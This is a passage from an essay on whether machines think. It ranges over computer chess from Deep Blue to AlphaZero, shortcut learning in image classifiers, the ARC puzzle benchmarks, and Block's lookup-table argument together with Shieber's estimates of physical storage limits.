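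The philosopher John Searle told the same reporter that Deep Blue mattered no more than a pocket calculator that adds better than we do. From a purely mathematical point of view, he said, chess is trivial, since both players see everything and every position has a best move. Shannon had pointed out in 1950 that every position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw, so two players of unlimited intellect would know the result before the first move. But he also calculated that a machine checking every line of play, at one per microsecond, would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. Knowing that a best move exists doesn't help a player find a good one in three minutes. Searle's argument would also apply to mathematics, since one could find a proof of any provable theorem by checking every possible proof in turn, yet few people would conclude that mathematics takes no thought.

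The computer scientist David Gelernter gave the calculator argument a neater form in Time's *How Hard Is Chess*, shortly after the 1997 match. People need their minds to do sums, but when a calculator does them, we conclude that sums don't require a mind, not that the calculator has one. He argued that we should say the same of chess. This works only if we already know that the machine has no mind, so it won't persuade anyone who doubts that. Gelernter thought it obvious, and wrote that Deep Blue has no more of a mind than a flowerpot.

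In a quotation on the site Quotewise, the linguist Noam Chomsky calls chess "about the dumbest question you can ask" of a machine, and says a machine's win is about as interesting as a front-end loader lifting more than an Olympic weightlifter. The comparison makes a fair point about psychology, because a machine can win at chess without teaching us how people think, just as a loader teaches us nothing about muscles. But it is a rather weak argument that Deep Blue doesn't think, because a loader does lift things. If thinking about chess is like lifting, then Deep Blue does what Kasparov does, with more power.

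Kasparov himself was drawn to both views. In the first game of the 1996 match, Deep Blue moved a pawn to a square where he could easily take it. In Time's *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence* he called this "a wonderful and extremely human move", one he might have played himself to break up Black's position. He later worked out that the machine had calculated far enough ahead to find that it would win the pawn back, so in its calculations the pawn was not a sacrifice. He thought less of the machine after losing the 1997 match. Cardiff University's *Leave it to the Machines* (2023) quotes him as saying that Deep Blue was "as intelligent as your alarm clock".

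Turing described something like the first reaction in 1948, when he wrote that playing chess against a set of written rules gives "a definite feeling that one is pitting one's wits against something alive" (quoted in Łupkowski, 2019, *Turing's 1948 'Paper Chess Machine' Test*). The pawn move shows that this feeling is weak evidence, at least in chess. The player sees only the moves, and a good move looks much the same whether it comes from insight or from a very long calculation.

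### Wanting to win

Donald Davidson, an American philosopher of language and mind, had a different reason for denying that chess programs think, one that doesn't depend on how they choose their moves. In "Representation and Interpretation" (1990, reprinted in *Problems of Rationality*, 2004), he argues that computers play chess only in a metaphorical sense.

To play chess, he says, you have to want to win, or at least understand what winning is, since a parent who lets a child win is still playing. Understanding winning takes a general idea of it that applies to other activities too, which in turn takes the idea of a rule and of doing something for its own sake. It also takes some ability to tell which activities are games. So anything that plays chess must have many concepts that have nothing to do with chess.

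Davidson reaches the same conclusion by looking at a single move. A player who moves a bishop in a game does so intentionally, and therefore for a reason. That reason combines a desire with a belief that the move may help to satisfy it. Davidson doubts that anything could have only one desire. Ordinary desires compete with one another, change with experience, and "grow stale with repeated frustration". Someone who wants to win at chess also wants dinner, and may resign a lost game to get it. Deep Blue had a score to maximise and no other goal that competed with it. Hofstadter's imaginary program, which was bored with chess, would have met Davidson's requirement of competing and changing desires.

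Davidson makes a similar point about beliefs. A computer can tell us when the Tuesday flight from Turin to London leaves, but he denies that it knows this, because it doesn't know what a flight is, where Turin is, or that Tuesday is a day of the week. Until a machine has much of the basic information that people have, we can say that information, ends and strategies are represented in it, but not that it has them.

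An advantage of this argument is that it is based on a machine's narrowness, not on its materials or mechanical workings. Davidson sees no reason in principle why an artefact couldn't think, and says he wouldn't change his opinion of Daniel Dennett's mental powers if he found that Dennett was made of silicon chips.

If he is right, Hofstadter was too quick to concede that playing chess doesn't take thought. Deep Blue would not be a counterexample, because it produced winning moves without playing. The argument depends little on the word "play", though it can seem to win by definition, since the moves were legal and Kasparov certainly took himself to have lost. Its serious claim is that nothing can have one belief or desire without having a great many, and a machine that does only one thing, however well, can't meet that condition.

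The essay is vague about how many is enough. A five-year-old can play chess with a fairly limited idea of what a convention is, and Davidson himself suggests elsewhere in the book that thoughtfulness comes in degrees. A machine can also come closer to meeting the condition. A language model can explain what a flight is, place Turin on the map and say what day follows Tuesday. That answers the complaint about missing information, but not the one about desires. Davidson also required a history of dealings with the things themselves, which knowing more facts doesn't provide.

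### How people do it

Anyone who says that Deep Blue searches *instead* of thinking has to suppose that human players do something other than search. In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, a strong player himself, showed chess positions to masters and asked them to choose a move while analysing aloud. In one session, reported by Shannon, the master examined 16 variations, from half a move to four and a half moves deep, and considered 44 positions in all. This is search in the same sense as the program's, only with far fewer positions. De Groot also found that the best players didn't look much further ahead than weaker experts, but spent their time on better moves.

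In *Perception in Chess* (1973), William Chase and Herbert Simon showed a board to a master, a good club player and a beginner for five seconds, then had each of them rebuild it from memory. When the position came from the middle of a real game, with about 25 pieces on the board, the master put back about 16 correctly at the first attempt, the club player about 8 and the beginner about 4. With the pieces placed at random, the master did no better than the others. So masters remember real positions better because they have learned to recognize familiar groups of pieces, tens of thousands of them by Simon's estimate, not because they have better memories in general. Recognizing a group brings to mind moves worth considering.

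The experiment had only three players. Later experiments with more players found that masters keep a small advantage even on random boards, perhaps because a few familiar groups of pieces turn up by chance, but the main result has held up well. Shannon had guessed something similar in 1950, writing that a master knows hundreds or perhaps thousands of standard situations and that recognising one of them guides the calculation.

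On this account a chess master finds regularities and then searches a little. If neither counts as thinking, it is hard to say when the master thinks during a game. One possible answer is that masters also make plans and explain them. They can learn a principle from one or two examples too, which Shannon singled out as something computers couldn't do. These abilities are good candidates for thought, but they concern how a player becomes good at chess and what else the player can do, and the winning moves don't reveal them.

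### Chess without a teacher, and without search

Deep Blue's judgement came from its designers, but AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, developed its own. David Silver and colleagues described it in the journal *Science* in 2018. They gave it the rules and a neural network that takes in a position and estimates how promising each legal move is and who is likely to win. The program then played against itself, more or less at random at first. Before each move it ran a search of 800 steps, using the network's estimates to decide which lines of play to follow. The search usually gave a better judgement than the network alone, so the training procedure adjusted the network to agree with the search and with the final result of the game. The improved network then made the next searches better.

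AlphaZero trained for nine hours on thousands of specialised chips, playing 44 million games. It then played 1,000 games against Stockfish, the strongest conventional program, winning 155 and losing 6. It examined about 60,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million, so it relied much less on search and more on judgement than Stockfish did. In 2022, Thomas McGrath and colleagues reported finding human chess ideas, such as the safety of the king, in the activity inside AlphaZero's network, although its training included no human games.

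A later experiment removed the search. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Anian Ruoss and colleagues at DeepMind used Stockfish to score the available moves in positions from 10 million human games, producing about 15 billion examples. They trained a network with 270 million adjustable numbers to predict the scores. The program plays the legal move with the highest predicted score, without considering any reply. In fast games on the website Lichess it reached a rating of 2895 against human opponents, around grandmaster level on that site. Fast games favour it because people have little time to calculate, and it handles repeated positions badly because its input is only the current board.

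This program scores about 30 legal moves per turn, fewer than the 44 positions that de Groot's master considered. Anyone who denied that Deep Blue thought because it searched so much needs another reason here. The obvious reason is that Stockfish did the searching in advance, for the training examples. A person studying one example a second, day and night, would need nearly five centuries to finish them. The objection then becomes that the network has only found regularities.

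But such networks may sometimes look ahead. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Erik Jenner and colleagues studied a network from Leela Chess Zero, an open project modelled on AlphaZero. They ran the network without its usual search, on puzzles with a single best line of play. They trained a small separate program to predict the best move two turns later from the network's internal activity, and it was right 92 per cent of the time. This alone would show only that the information was there, so they also replaced the network's activity for a single square with its activity from a slightly altered position. When the square was the destination of that future move, the network's choice of its present move often changed sharply. The network therefore seems to use the later move in choosing the earlier one.

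Diogo Cruz extended the work in 2025 and found signs that the network processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead, and about alternative lines as well as the best one, though how far it looks depends heavily on the position. That same year, Elias Sandmann and colleagues found that the network's middle layers sometimes solve a puzzle correctly before later layers override the answer. None of this amounts to minimax, but it does show that finding regularities and searching aren't always alternatives. A network trained only to give good answers may learn some form of look-ahead because it helps the network find them.

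In a 2025 *PNAS* paper, Lisa Schut and colleagues tried to teach grandmasters chess ideas taken from AlphaZero. They looked for patterns in its internal activity that distinguished the lines it preferred from ones it rejected, and kept those that were rare in human games and that a weaker copy of the program could learn from examples. Four grandmasters tried puzzles built around these patterns, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles of the same types. All four did better the second time. Four players aren't many, and some of the gain may have come from getting used to the puzzles. Still, if the result holds up, AlphaZero had found something about chess that some of the best players in the world hadn't, and that they could learn and use.

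The grandmasters had to learn from examples because AlphaZero can't explain its moves. When a human master plays a strange move, we can ask why and then ask follow-up questions. We can also change the rules. A person told that today's game has no castling will start adjusting at once, whereas researchers who wanted AlphaZero to play that variant and eight others retrained it from scratch for each. A few minutes' conversation would give us information about abilities like these that winning games doesn't.

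### Moving the goalposts

Shannon had said that people would either accept that machines can think or narrow their concept of thinking. Most narrowed it. Paul Saffo, a technology forecaster, asked in the 1996 newspaper story what "the new arbitrary measure" would be, and suggested the board game Go, or filling in a tax form without being audited. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, but few people changed their minds about whether machines think.

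This is the AI effect, the habit Gonçalves complained of. Hofstadter described it in 1979, in the same book as his chess forecast. His version, which he credited to the computer scientist Larry Tesler, was "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet." Turing had anticipated the effect in "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", where he lists things people say a machine could never do and remarks that describing a method by which a machine could do one of them makes little impression. People feel that the method, whatever it may be, "is really rather base".

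Turing's remark is a good answer to anyone who treats knowing how a machine does something as reason enough to deny that it thinks. The brain presumably uses some method too. If psychologists worked it out in full, we shouldn't conclude that people had never been thinking, and we don't think less of chess masters because de Groot and Chase and Simon worked out part of their method.

How a machine plays chess can still be a reason to revise what we infer from its success. Deep Blue could only play chess, and it won by examining vastly more positions than any person could. Before 1997 one could reasonably believe that nothing so narrow would ever beat Kasparov, and afterwards it was equally reasonable to drop that belief and count chess as weaker evidence of thought. In this sense it is correct to reply that what we learned from Deep Blue was about chess, not thinking. We learned that an opponent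 with enough speed can replace most of a master's judgement with calculation. Nobody knew this in 1950, and the shape of the game tree didn't guarantee it.

Some researchers thought the field could have learned more from chess. John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, wrote in a 1997 review called *AI as Sport* that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time breeding fruit flies to race. He preferred work such as Barbara Liskov's study of endgames, which showed that chess books teach players to win certain endgames by comparing two positions to see whether one improves on the other, rather than by following a procedure. McCarthy thought such comparisons were an important part of human intelligence and that machines would need them, but a program can win tournaments without helping to explain how they work.

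A new standard for machine thinking moves the goalposts unfairly if the only reason for it is that machines haven't met it yet. Davidson's demand for a wide range of beliefs and desires is fair, because he argued for it without reference to what machines had recently done, and because it would also rule out an equally narrow human being if there were one. The standard Hofstadter proposed in 1996 to replace chess is harder to defend. He said that music and literature need a soul in a way that chess doesn't, and that it would be "a terrible thing" if a computer produced either at an artistic level. That is more a preference about how things should turn out than a reason to expect it. He later moved away from this position, telling an interviewer in 2023, after several months of language models that could write passable verse, that some of his core beliefs about minds and machines were collapsing.

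## Is recognising patterns a kind of thinking?

The chess network that Ruoss and colleagues trained on Stockfish's scores plays at about grandmaster level without considering any replies to its moves. People who hesitate to call this thinking tend to say that the network has only found regularities in its examples. The claim that finding regularities falls short of thinking needs an argument, and a much simpler program makes the issue easier to see.

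### Wolves, huskies and snow

Suppose a program has to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It receives only two facts about each photograph: whether there is snow in the background, and whether the animal's ears look rounded, as a wolf's tend to, or pointed, like a husky's. It learns from twenty photographs. All ten wolves stand in snow and none of the ten huskies does. The ears are a less reliable clue because the camera angle varies. They look rounded in eight of the wolf photographs and two of the husky ones.

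The program adds up a weight for each feature it finds, plus a constant, and answers "wolf" if the total is above zero. All the weights start at zero. Whenever the total for a wolf is too low, the program raises the weights of the features in that photograph, and whenever the total for a husky is too high, it lowers the weights of the features in that one. Snow appears with every wolf and no husky, so the examples only raise its weight. Eight photographs raise the weight of rounded ears and two lower it. Logistic regression, a standard version of this procedure, gives weights of about 4 for snow and 1 for rounded ears, with a constant of −2.5, when a mild penalty is added to stop the weights growing for ever.

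A wolf in snow with rounded ears then scores 4 + 1 − 2.5 = 2.5, and the program correctly answers "wolf". It gets all twenty photographs right, including the two of wolves whose ears look pointed, which score 1.5. But a husky in snow with pointed ears also scores 4 − 2.5 = 1.5, so the program calls it a wolf. A wolf on grass with rounded ears scores 1 − 2.5 = −1.5, so the program calls it a husky, although the ears alone would have given the right answer in both cases.

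So the program has learned to detect snow, with a small adjustment for ears. It could not have learned from its twenty photographs that this was a mistake, because snow and wolves always appeared together. If we add ten wolves on grass and ten huskies in snow, with the ears as reliable as before, the same procedure gives snow a weight of zero and relies on the ears.

Marco Ribeiro and colleagues built a real classifier of this kind for *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). They deliberately chose the twenty training photographs to make the program go wrong, though people often retell the story as an accident. On 60 further photographs it answered "wolf" wherever there was snow, or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal's colour or pose. The researchers then showed ten of its answers to 27 students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight of the answers were right, but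 the students could learn very little from them about what the program had learned, and ten students trusted it. Only three did after the researchers showed them which parts of a picture had decided the answer.

### The case that this is not thought

Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s, appeared to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was right about nine times in ten when the questioner knew the answer, and less than one time in ten when the questioner didn't. Questioners leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof and straightened up when the count reached the right number, and Hans had learned to stop when they moved. This took impressive perception, since the questioners weren't aware of their own movements, but it wasn't arithmetic.

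Researchers now use the horse's name for programs that succeed in the same way. In 2019 Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues examined a classifier that was good at recognising photographs of horses, and found that it often relied on a photographer's tag in the corner of about a fifth of the horse pictures. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, the classifier labelled it "horse".

Robert Geirhos and colleagues call the general problem shortcut learning. In 2018 they made pictures that gave the shape of one thing the texture of another, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 96 per cent of the time, and a standard network of the period chose it 22 per cent of the time. In 2023 a Google network with 22 billion adjustable numbers chose the shape 87 per cent of the time, so the preference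 for texture was not permanent in such systems.

Errors on pictures altered to mislead a classifier are harder to fix. In 2014 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues took a photograph that a network had labelled a panda with 58 per cent confidence and changed it too slightly for anyone to see. The network then labelled it a gibbon with 99 per cent confidence. They argued that networks are vulnerable because, rather like the wolf program, they add up many weighted numbers. A picture might consist of 150,000 numbers. If each has a weight of about 0.01, positive or negative, then shifting every number by 0.007 in the direction that raises the score adds 150,000 × 0.007 × 0.01, or about 10 points. In a standard test on small photographs, the best defended network of 2024 was right about only 74 per cent of pictures after tampering, compared with roughly 90 per cent for people.

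In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues tested whether the networks were responding to noise. They altered photographs so that a network mistook a dog for a cat, for example, relabelled each picture with the mistaken name, and trained a new network only on these pictures. Nearly every label looked wrong to a person, yet the new network correctly named 63 per cent of ordinary photographs from ten categories, where guessing would get 10 per cent. So the patterns invisible to people were real regularities that do distinguish cats from dogs. This weakens the complaint that such a network has found nothing, but supports the complaint that it hasn't found what we mean by "cat".

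Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the mathematics of cause and effect, has a deeper objection. In a 2018 interview he said that all the impressive achievements of deep learning "amount to just curve fitting". Curve fitting means choosing a formula that passes close to the data, as the wolf program does when it settles on 4, 1 and −2.5. Pearl argues that such a formula describes which things occur together, but not what would happen if somebody changed one of them. Snow goes with wolves in the photographs, but removing the snow wouldn't change the animal. He holds that a learner needs a model of causes to answer questions about interventions, or about what would have happened otherwise, and that more data of the same kind won't supply one. He is right about a program that only receives photographs, but his objection applies less to a learner that can act and watch the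 results.

### The case that it is

Turing says many people are sure that machines could never be kind, or enjoy strawberries and cream, because they have seen thousands of machines, all ugly and limited, and generalise from them. He calls this "scientific induction" and says that a burnt child who avoids the fire is also applying it, mostly without knowing. He adds that induction needs a large and varied sample, or we may, like most English children, "decide that everybody speaks English, and that it is silly to learn French".

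Those English children have made the same mistake as the wolf program. Everyone they have met speaks English, just as every wolf in the photographs stands in snow. The children certainly think, so taking a shortcut is poor evidence that a learner doesn't think. A thinking learner with the same sample would probably have made the same mistake.

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad goes further and argues that cognition *is* categorisation, by which he means learning to do the right thing with the right kind of thing, such as eating mushrooms and leaving toadstools. To do this, a creature must ignore most of what it perceives and keep only what distinguishes one kind from another. He cites Funes, a Jorge Luis Borges character who remembers every detail of every moment and so struggles to see why one word should cover a dog seen from the side and the same dog seen from the front. On Harnad's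 view, picking out the features that matter is the hard part of thinking.

Howard Margolis, a social scientist, argued in *Patterns, Thinking, and Cognition* (1987) that judgement is pattern recognition and that the reasons people give for a judgement mostly come afterwards. One of his examples is a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and you must decide which to turn over to test the rule that any card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most people choose E alone, or E and 4, the cards that match the words of the rule. The right answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, but no letter behind the 4 could. People who choose wrongly still explain their choice with confidence.

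Chase and Simon found that chess masters recognise more than they calculate. If recognising patterns is not thinking, then much of what we call human thinking isn't thinking either. But it doesn't follow that everything that finds regularities thinks. The immune system learns to recognise viruses, and few people would say it thinks.

Hofstadter puts analogy at the core of thought, and his favourite example shows what recognising a pattern can involve. If *abc* changes to *abd*, what should *xyz* change to? The obvious rule is to replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet, but nothing follows *z*. One could follow a more literal rule, replacing the last letter with *d*, and answer *xyd*. Many people prefer *wyz*. They notice that *z* ends the alphabet as *a* begins it, so they reverse the rule and move the first letter back by one. They have found a regularity, seen it fail,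 and found a better one that keeps the spirit of the first.

In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Melanie Mitchell, who built a program for these puzzles with Hofstadter, discusses why today's AI doesn't "think" or "reason" like humans and how to measure machine cognition better.

Both sides can agree that the wolf program and people both find regularities. They disagree about what else thinking takes. An English child who goes to Calais will within minutes drop the rule that everybody speaks English, while the wolf program will go on calling huskies wolves until somebody retrains it. So it matters whether a learner can notice that a rule has failed, and how much experience it needs to find another. We can test both by giving the learner problems with regularities it has never met.

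### Puzzles with a new rule each time

Mikhail Bongard, a Soviet computer scientist, published a hundred visual puzzles in a 1967 book on machine recognition. Each shows six small drawings on the left and six on the right, and the solver must say what separates the two groups. In an easy one, the left has triangles and the right has four-sided figures. Others are much harder. Because each puzzle has its own rule, practice on one gives little direct help with the next. In 2024 Antonia Wüst and colleagues found that language models able to read images often failed to solve them, sometimes on ideas as simple as which way a spiral turns.

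François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, gave this approach a theory in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that skill at a task doesn't measure intelligence, because a designer can produce any amount of skill with enough built-in knowledge or training examples. Deep Blue's designers built in chess knowledge, and the chess network learned from 15 billion examples. Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets. If one person learns to play chess as well in a month as another does in ten years, they have the same skill, but the first learned it more intelligently.

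Chollet's test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus or ARC, consists of puzzles with coloured grids. The solver sees about three "before" grids, each with its "after", and must produce the "after" for a new grid. The rule might be to keep only the largest shape, or to continue a line until it hits a wall. People need only basic ideas such as objects and counting. The wolf program couldn't learn such a rule, because three examples would leave its weights almost undetermined.

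For years ARC was the best evidence for the sceptics. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, reports in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* that the best language models went from 0 per cent in 2020 to 5 per cent in 2024, though they had improved enormously at nearly everything else. Then in December 2024 OpenAI's o3, which works through a problem at length before it answers, scored 87.5 per cent using 172 times the computation of its low-compute setting. Models that answer immediately were still doing poorly on the same puzzles in March 2026. The sceptics were therefore right about programs that only apply regularities they have already learned. Finding a new regularity seems to require working through the puzzle before answering.

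In a post quoted by Willison (2025), Chollet said that a system that passes has "non-zero fluid intelligence", meaning some ability to solve unfamiliar problems, but that passing reveals little about how much it has. By then he was preparing harder tests. One was ARC-AGI-2, which has more complex puzzles of the same type. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 contest scored 24 per cent on it. A year later the best entry scored 91.25 per cent, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). The contest limits computing power. Without that limit, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored 95.8 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

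The contest entries bear on whether thinking is search or pattern-matching. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes one that scored 87.22 on the public leaderboard. Several copies of a language model each write small programs that might turn "before" into "after", run them on the examples, and revise them. The model uses its training to suggest likely rules, and testing eliminates the wrong ones. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, used no neural network. Their program searches for the shortest rule that fits the examples, and it solved 13.33 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.000035 each. As their title indicates, they see search and pattern-matching as parts of thinking, which seems more sensible than asking which of the two is real thinking.

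### Learning the rules of a game

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with small games that come without instructions. A player must press buttons, watch what happens, and work out both the rules and the goal. The score depends on how few actions the player needs compared with human testers. People solved every game. According to Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, every leading model at the time scored below 1 per cent, and the best scored 0.5 per cent.

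This advantage lasted less than six months. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7 per cent, for $26,098, in the standard set-up, where the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. In a set-up that also preserves its reasoning between moves, it scored 99.9 per cent for $18,817. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of the levels. By December, according to Faisal, GPT-6.2 had reached 100 per cent with its reasoning preserved, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led in the standard set-up with 81.2. The standard set-up is fairer for comparing companies' models, but the other seems a better guide to whether a machine can learn an unfamiliar game, since people don't forget their reasoning after every move.

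ARC Prize found that Astra wrote down the mechanics of each game as logical rules, in a shorthand it invented as it played, and used them to plan. The wolf program does nothing like this. A player that presses a button to find out what it does is also intervening, so Pearl's complaint about passive data no longer applies, at least inside the game. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of language models, has argued for years that machines need explicit models of this kind. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he calls the result vindicating and impressive, but says that the key question is how robust the ability is and that we don't know much about how the system works. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, which the world outside them often lacks.

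After these scores, sceptics can no longer argue that machines only apply regularities from their training and fail when they meet a new one, because the puzzles were designed to detect that failure. ARC Prize had expected the number of actions to keep separating people from machines, but it has dropped that forecast. It still denies that Astra has general intelligence, and it had said when it launched the games that a perfect score wouldn't prove that. Its next test, due in early 2027, is meant to measure whether a machine can come up with new ideas.

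Only the question of efficiency remains from Chollet's distinction. Human testers cost ARC Prize about $12.78 a game, so the $18,817 spent on Astra's best run would have paid for people to play nearly 1,500 games, far more than the test contains. But prices fall quickly, and the price of computing is an odd measure of whether something thinks. It is better to ask how much experience the model needed. The score counts the actions the model takes in each game but not its practice in training. Chollet's definition would count that practice against the model, just as it would count a childhood of playing games against a person, but nobody yet knows how to put the two on one scale.

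## Could a machine converse by looking up its answers?

Under Chollet's definition, the more practice a machine needs to gain a skill, the less intelligent it is. The extreme case is the lookup-table machine, which has every reply stored in advance and never works anything out. Ned Block used this imaginary machine in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) to argue that no amount of good conversation guarantees thought.

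Block's target is behaviourism about intelligence, the view that being intelligent is nothing more than being able to behave in certain ways. By "intelligence" he means having thought or reason, not being cleverer than other people. He starts by building the best behaviourist definition he can. Defining intelligence as passing Turing's test fails because some judges are gullible and others might hold a "machinish" style against a machine that does think. So Block drops the judge and asks only that the replies be "sensible", granting for the sake of argument that somebody could say exactly what that means. Defining intelligence as a tendency to reply sensibly also fails, because a paralysed person can think without replying, and so could a machine that saw no advantage in looking clever. He therefore defines conversational intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies to any series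 of remarks, "whatever they may be".

### Aunt Bertha's machine

Block then describes a machine that fits the definition. English has a finite number of words, and people can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite. Block imagines a very large team of programmers listing every one in which one party's remarks are sensible throughout. To make the replies convincing, the programmers write what one person with one history would say, such as Block's Aunt Bertha.

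Suppose the judge types "Do you like jazz?" The machine searches its list for conversations that begin with that question, picks one at random and types its second line, which might be "Not since my husband took up the trumpet." The judge asks whether he is any good. The machine now keeps only the conversations that begin with those three lines, picks one and types its fourth line. It seems to remember the husband, but it has only matched strings of letters. In a second version, the programmers choose a single reply to each remark in each context, and the list becomes a branching tree.

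If the programmers have done their job, the machine can reply sensibly to anything, so it counts as intelligent under the definition. But Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. He compares the machine to a two-way radio, which also produces sensible replies without being intelligent. A radio, however, needs a person at the other end to hear the questions. The machine has the capacity to reply itself, because the programmers finished their work before the conversation began, but Block still holds that it doesn't think.

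Block concludes that psychologism is true, meaning that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal process that produces it. Two systems could match in everything they do, and everything they would do, while only one of them thinks. Psychologism excludes some processes as too poor to count as intelligent, but it doesn't require thinkers to work as we do. Block imagines Martians who trade with us and enjoy our films but whose psychology is very different from ours, and he says it would be crude chauvinism to deny that they think.

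Block argues that a program can have intelligence of its own and not merely display its programmers'. A machine with general methods of learning and solving problems would do so, just as our intelligence is our own although our parents did much to produce it. The table is unintelligent because its processing is so elementary, and it would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it instead of people. Block admits that he can't say much about the "richness" that a thinker's processing must have. But he argues that we can reject a definition without having a better one, as we could if a definition of life implied that paper clips were alive.

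### How big the table would be

If the judge can choose from only 1,000 remarks at each turn, one turn needs 1,000 stored replies. Two turns need a million, because any second remark can follow any first remark, and ten turns need 1,000¹⁰, or 10³⁰. If ten billion people each wrote one reply a second, they would need about three trillion years to finish, more than 200 times the age of the universe.

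Real judges have far more choice. Block takes 10¹⁵ as the number of meaningful twenty-word sentences, a figure he calls arbitrary, and supposes that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them. That makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations. The tree needs only one reply to each series of the judge's own remarks, so if the judge types half the sentences, it needs about 10⁷⁵⁰ replies. That is still far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

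The computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, counted more carefully. He let the judge type up to 500 characters at a time, using the 10,000 most common English words, a few invented words or names, and up to ten punctuation marks. In a draft of the paper, he estimated that this allows about 10³⁶⁷ different remarks in a single turn. The observable universe has a volume of only about 2 × 10¹⁸⁵ cubic Planck lengths (the Planck length is the scale below which physicists expect ordinary ideas of distance to break down). Even with one reply stored in each Planck-sized cube, the universe could not hold a reply to every possible opening remark. For fifty exchanges, McDermott's final figure was about 10²²²⁷⁸ nodes, or points in the tree.

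Block had anticipated this kind of objection and thought it left his argument intact. He was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and a machine that is merely conceivable is enough to refute such a claim. If intelligence were the capacity to reply sensibly, nothing could have the capacity without the intelligence, whatever the laws of physics. Block argued that treating the link between the two as a law of psychology would not help, because people with our psychology could live in a universe whose physics left more room for storage, and a lookup table there would be a counterexample.

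He also has a fair answer to the objection that the machine works only up to a fixed time limit. People have a limit too, since nobody could pass a five-hundred-year test.

### How long could it last?

In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber accepts that Block is right in principle and notes that Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had sketched the same objection in 1956. He asks how long a test the machine could pass if it had to fit inside our universe.

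His calculation starts from Shannon's estimate that ordinary English carries about one bit of information per character. Given the text before it, each character is on average about as uncertain as a coin toss. A text of 10 characters can then go about 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways, and a text of 11 characters about 2,048. Since the table needs an entry for each, every extra character doubles its size. The longest conversation a store can cover therefore depends on how many doublings it has room for, which is the base-2 logarithm of its capacity.

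To estimate the universe's storage capacity, Shieber assumes one bit in every cube a Planck length across, because storing anything more finely would take so much energy that the region would collapse into a black hole. That gives about 10¹⁰⁵ bits per cubic metre. The part of the universe that could have affected us since the Big Bang is smaller than 10⁷⁹ cubic metres, so it holds at most 10¹⁸⁴ bits. He rounds this up to 10²⁰⁰, whose base-2 logarithm is about 670. At five characters a word, 670 characters is roughly 140 words, which takes less than a minute to say. Even if the universe could hold 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, the limit would be under five minutes.

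*There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014) lowers the limit. With a newer figure for the age of the universe and the same speaking rate, the first method gives 36.6 seconds. But a machine can't use an entry stored a billion light years away, because the answer would take a billion years to arrive. In a 36.6-second test, it can use only what is stored within 36.6 light-seconds. That smaller store covers only 27.2 seconds of talk, which shrinks the usable store again, and the limit settles at 27.1 seconds. This limit no longer depends on the size of the universe. If the information a region can hold depends on its surface area rather than its volume, as work on quantum gravity suggests, the limit falls to about 18 seconds. A store with a radius of one mile, holding a trillion bits per cubic centimetre, would cover 5.6 seconds of talk.

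Block hoped that infinitely divisible matter might let the lookup table fit inside something the size of a head. Shieber replies that the limit set by surface area holds however finely matter divides. That seems a good answer about our universe, but it doesn't affect Block's claim that such a machine is conceivable.

I would give the limit in words more weight than the limit in seconds. Shieber assumes 200 spoken words a minute, but Turing's players type, and in the tree version the machine's replies take up time without making the table any bigger. At Shieber's rate, 27 seconds is about 90 words. A judge who types 40 words a minute would need more than two minutes to produce them, so the largest table physics allows might last for much of a five-minute chat if the judge writes little. The one-mile store, already far beyond anything people could build, would run out after about 19 words.

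A machine doesn't need a full table to answer the questions a judge happens to ask, since storing one conversation takes very little room. Shieber replies that the judge's questions are a sample. If a machine handles most of a random sample of conversations, it can probably handle most possible conversations, and our confidence grows quickly with the sample size. Suppose a machine can handle at most half of all possible conversations. The chance that it would handle more than three quarters of 100 conversations chosen at random is less than about 1 in 500, and for 1,000 conversations it is about 1 in 10²⁷.

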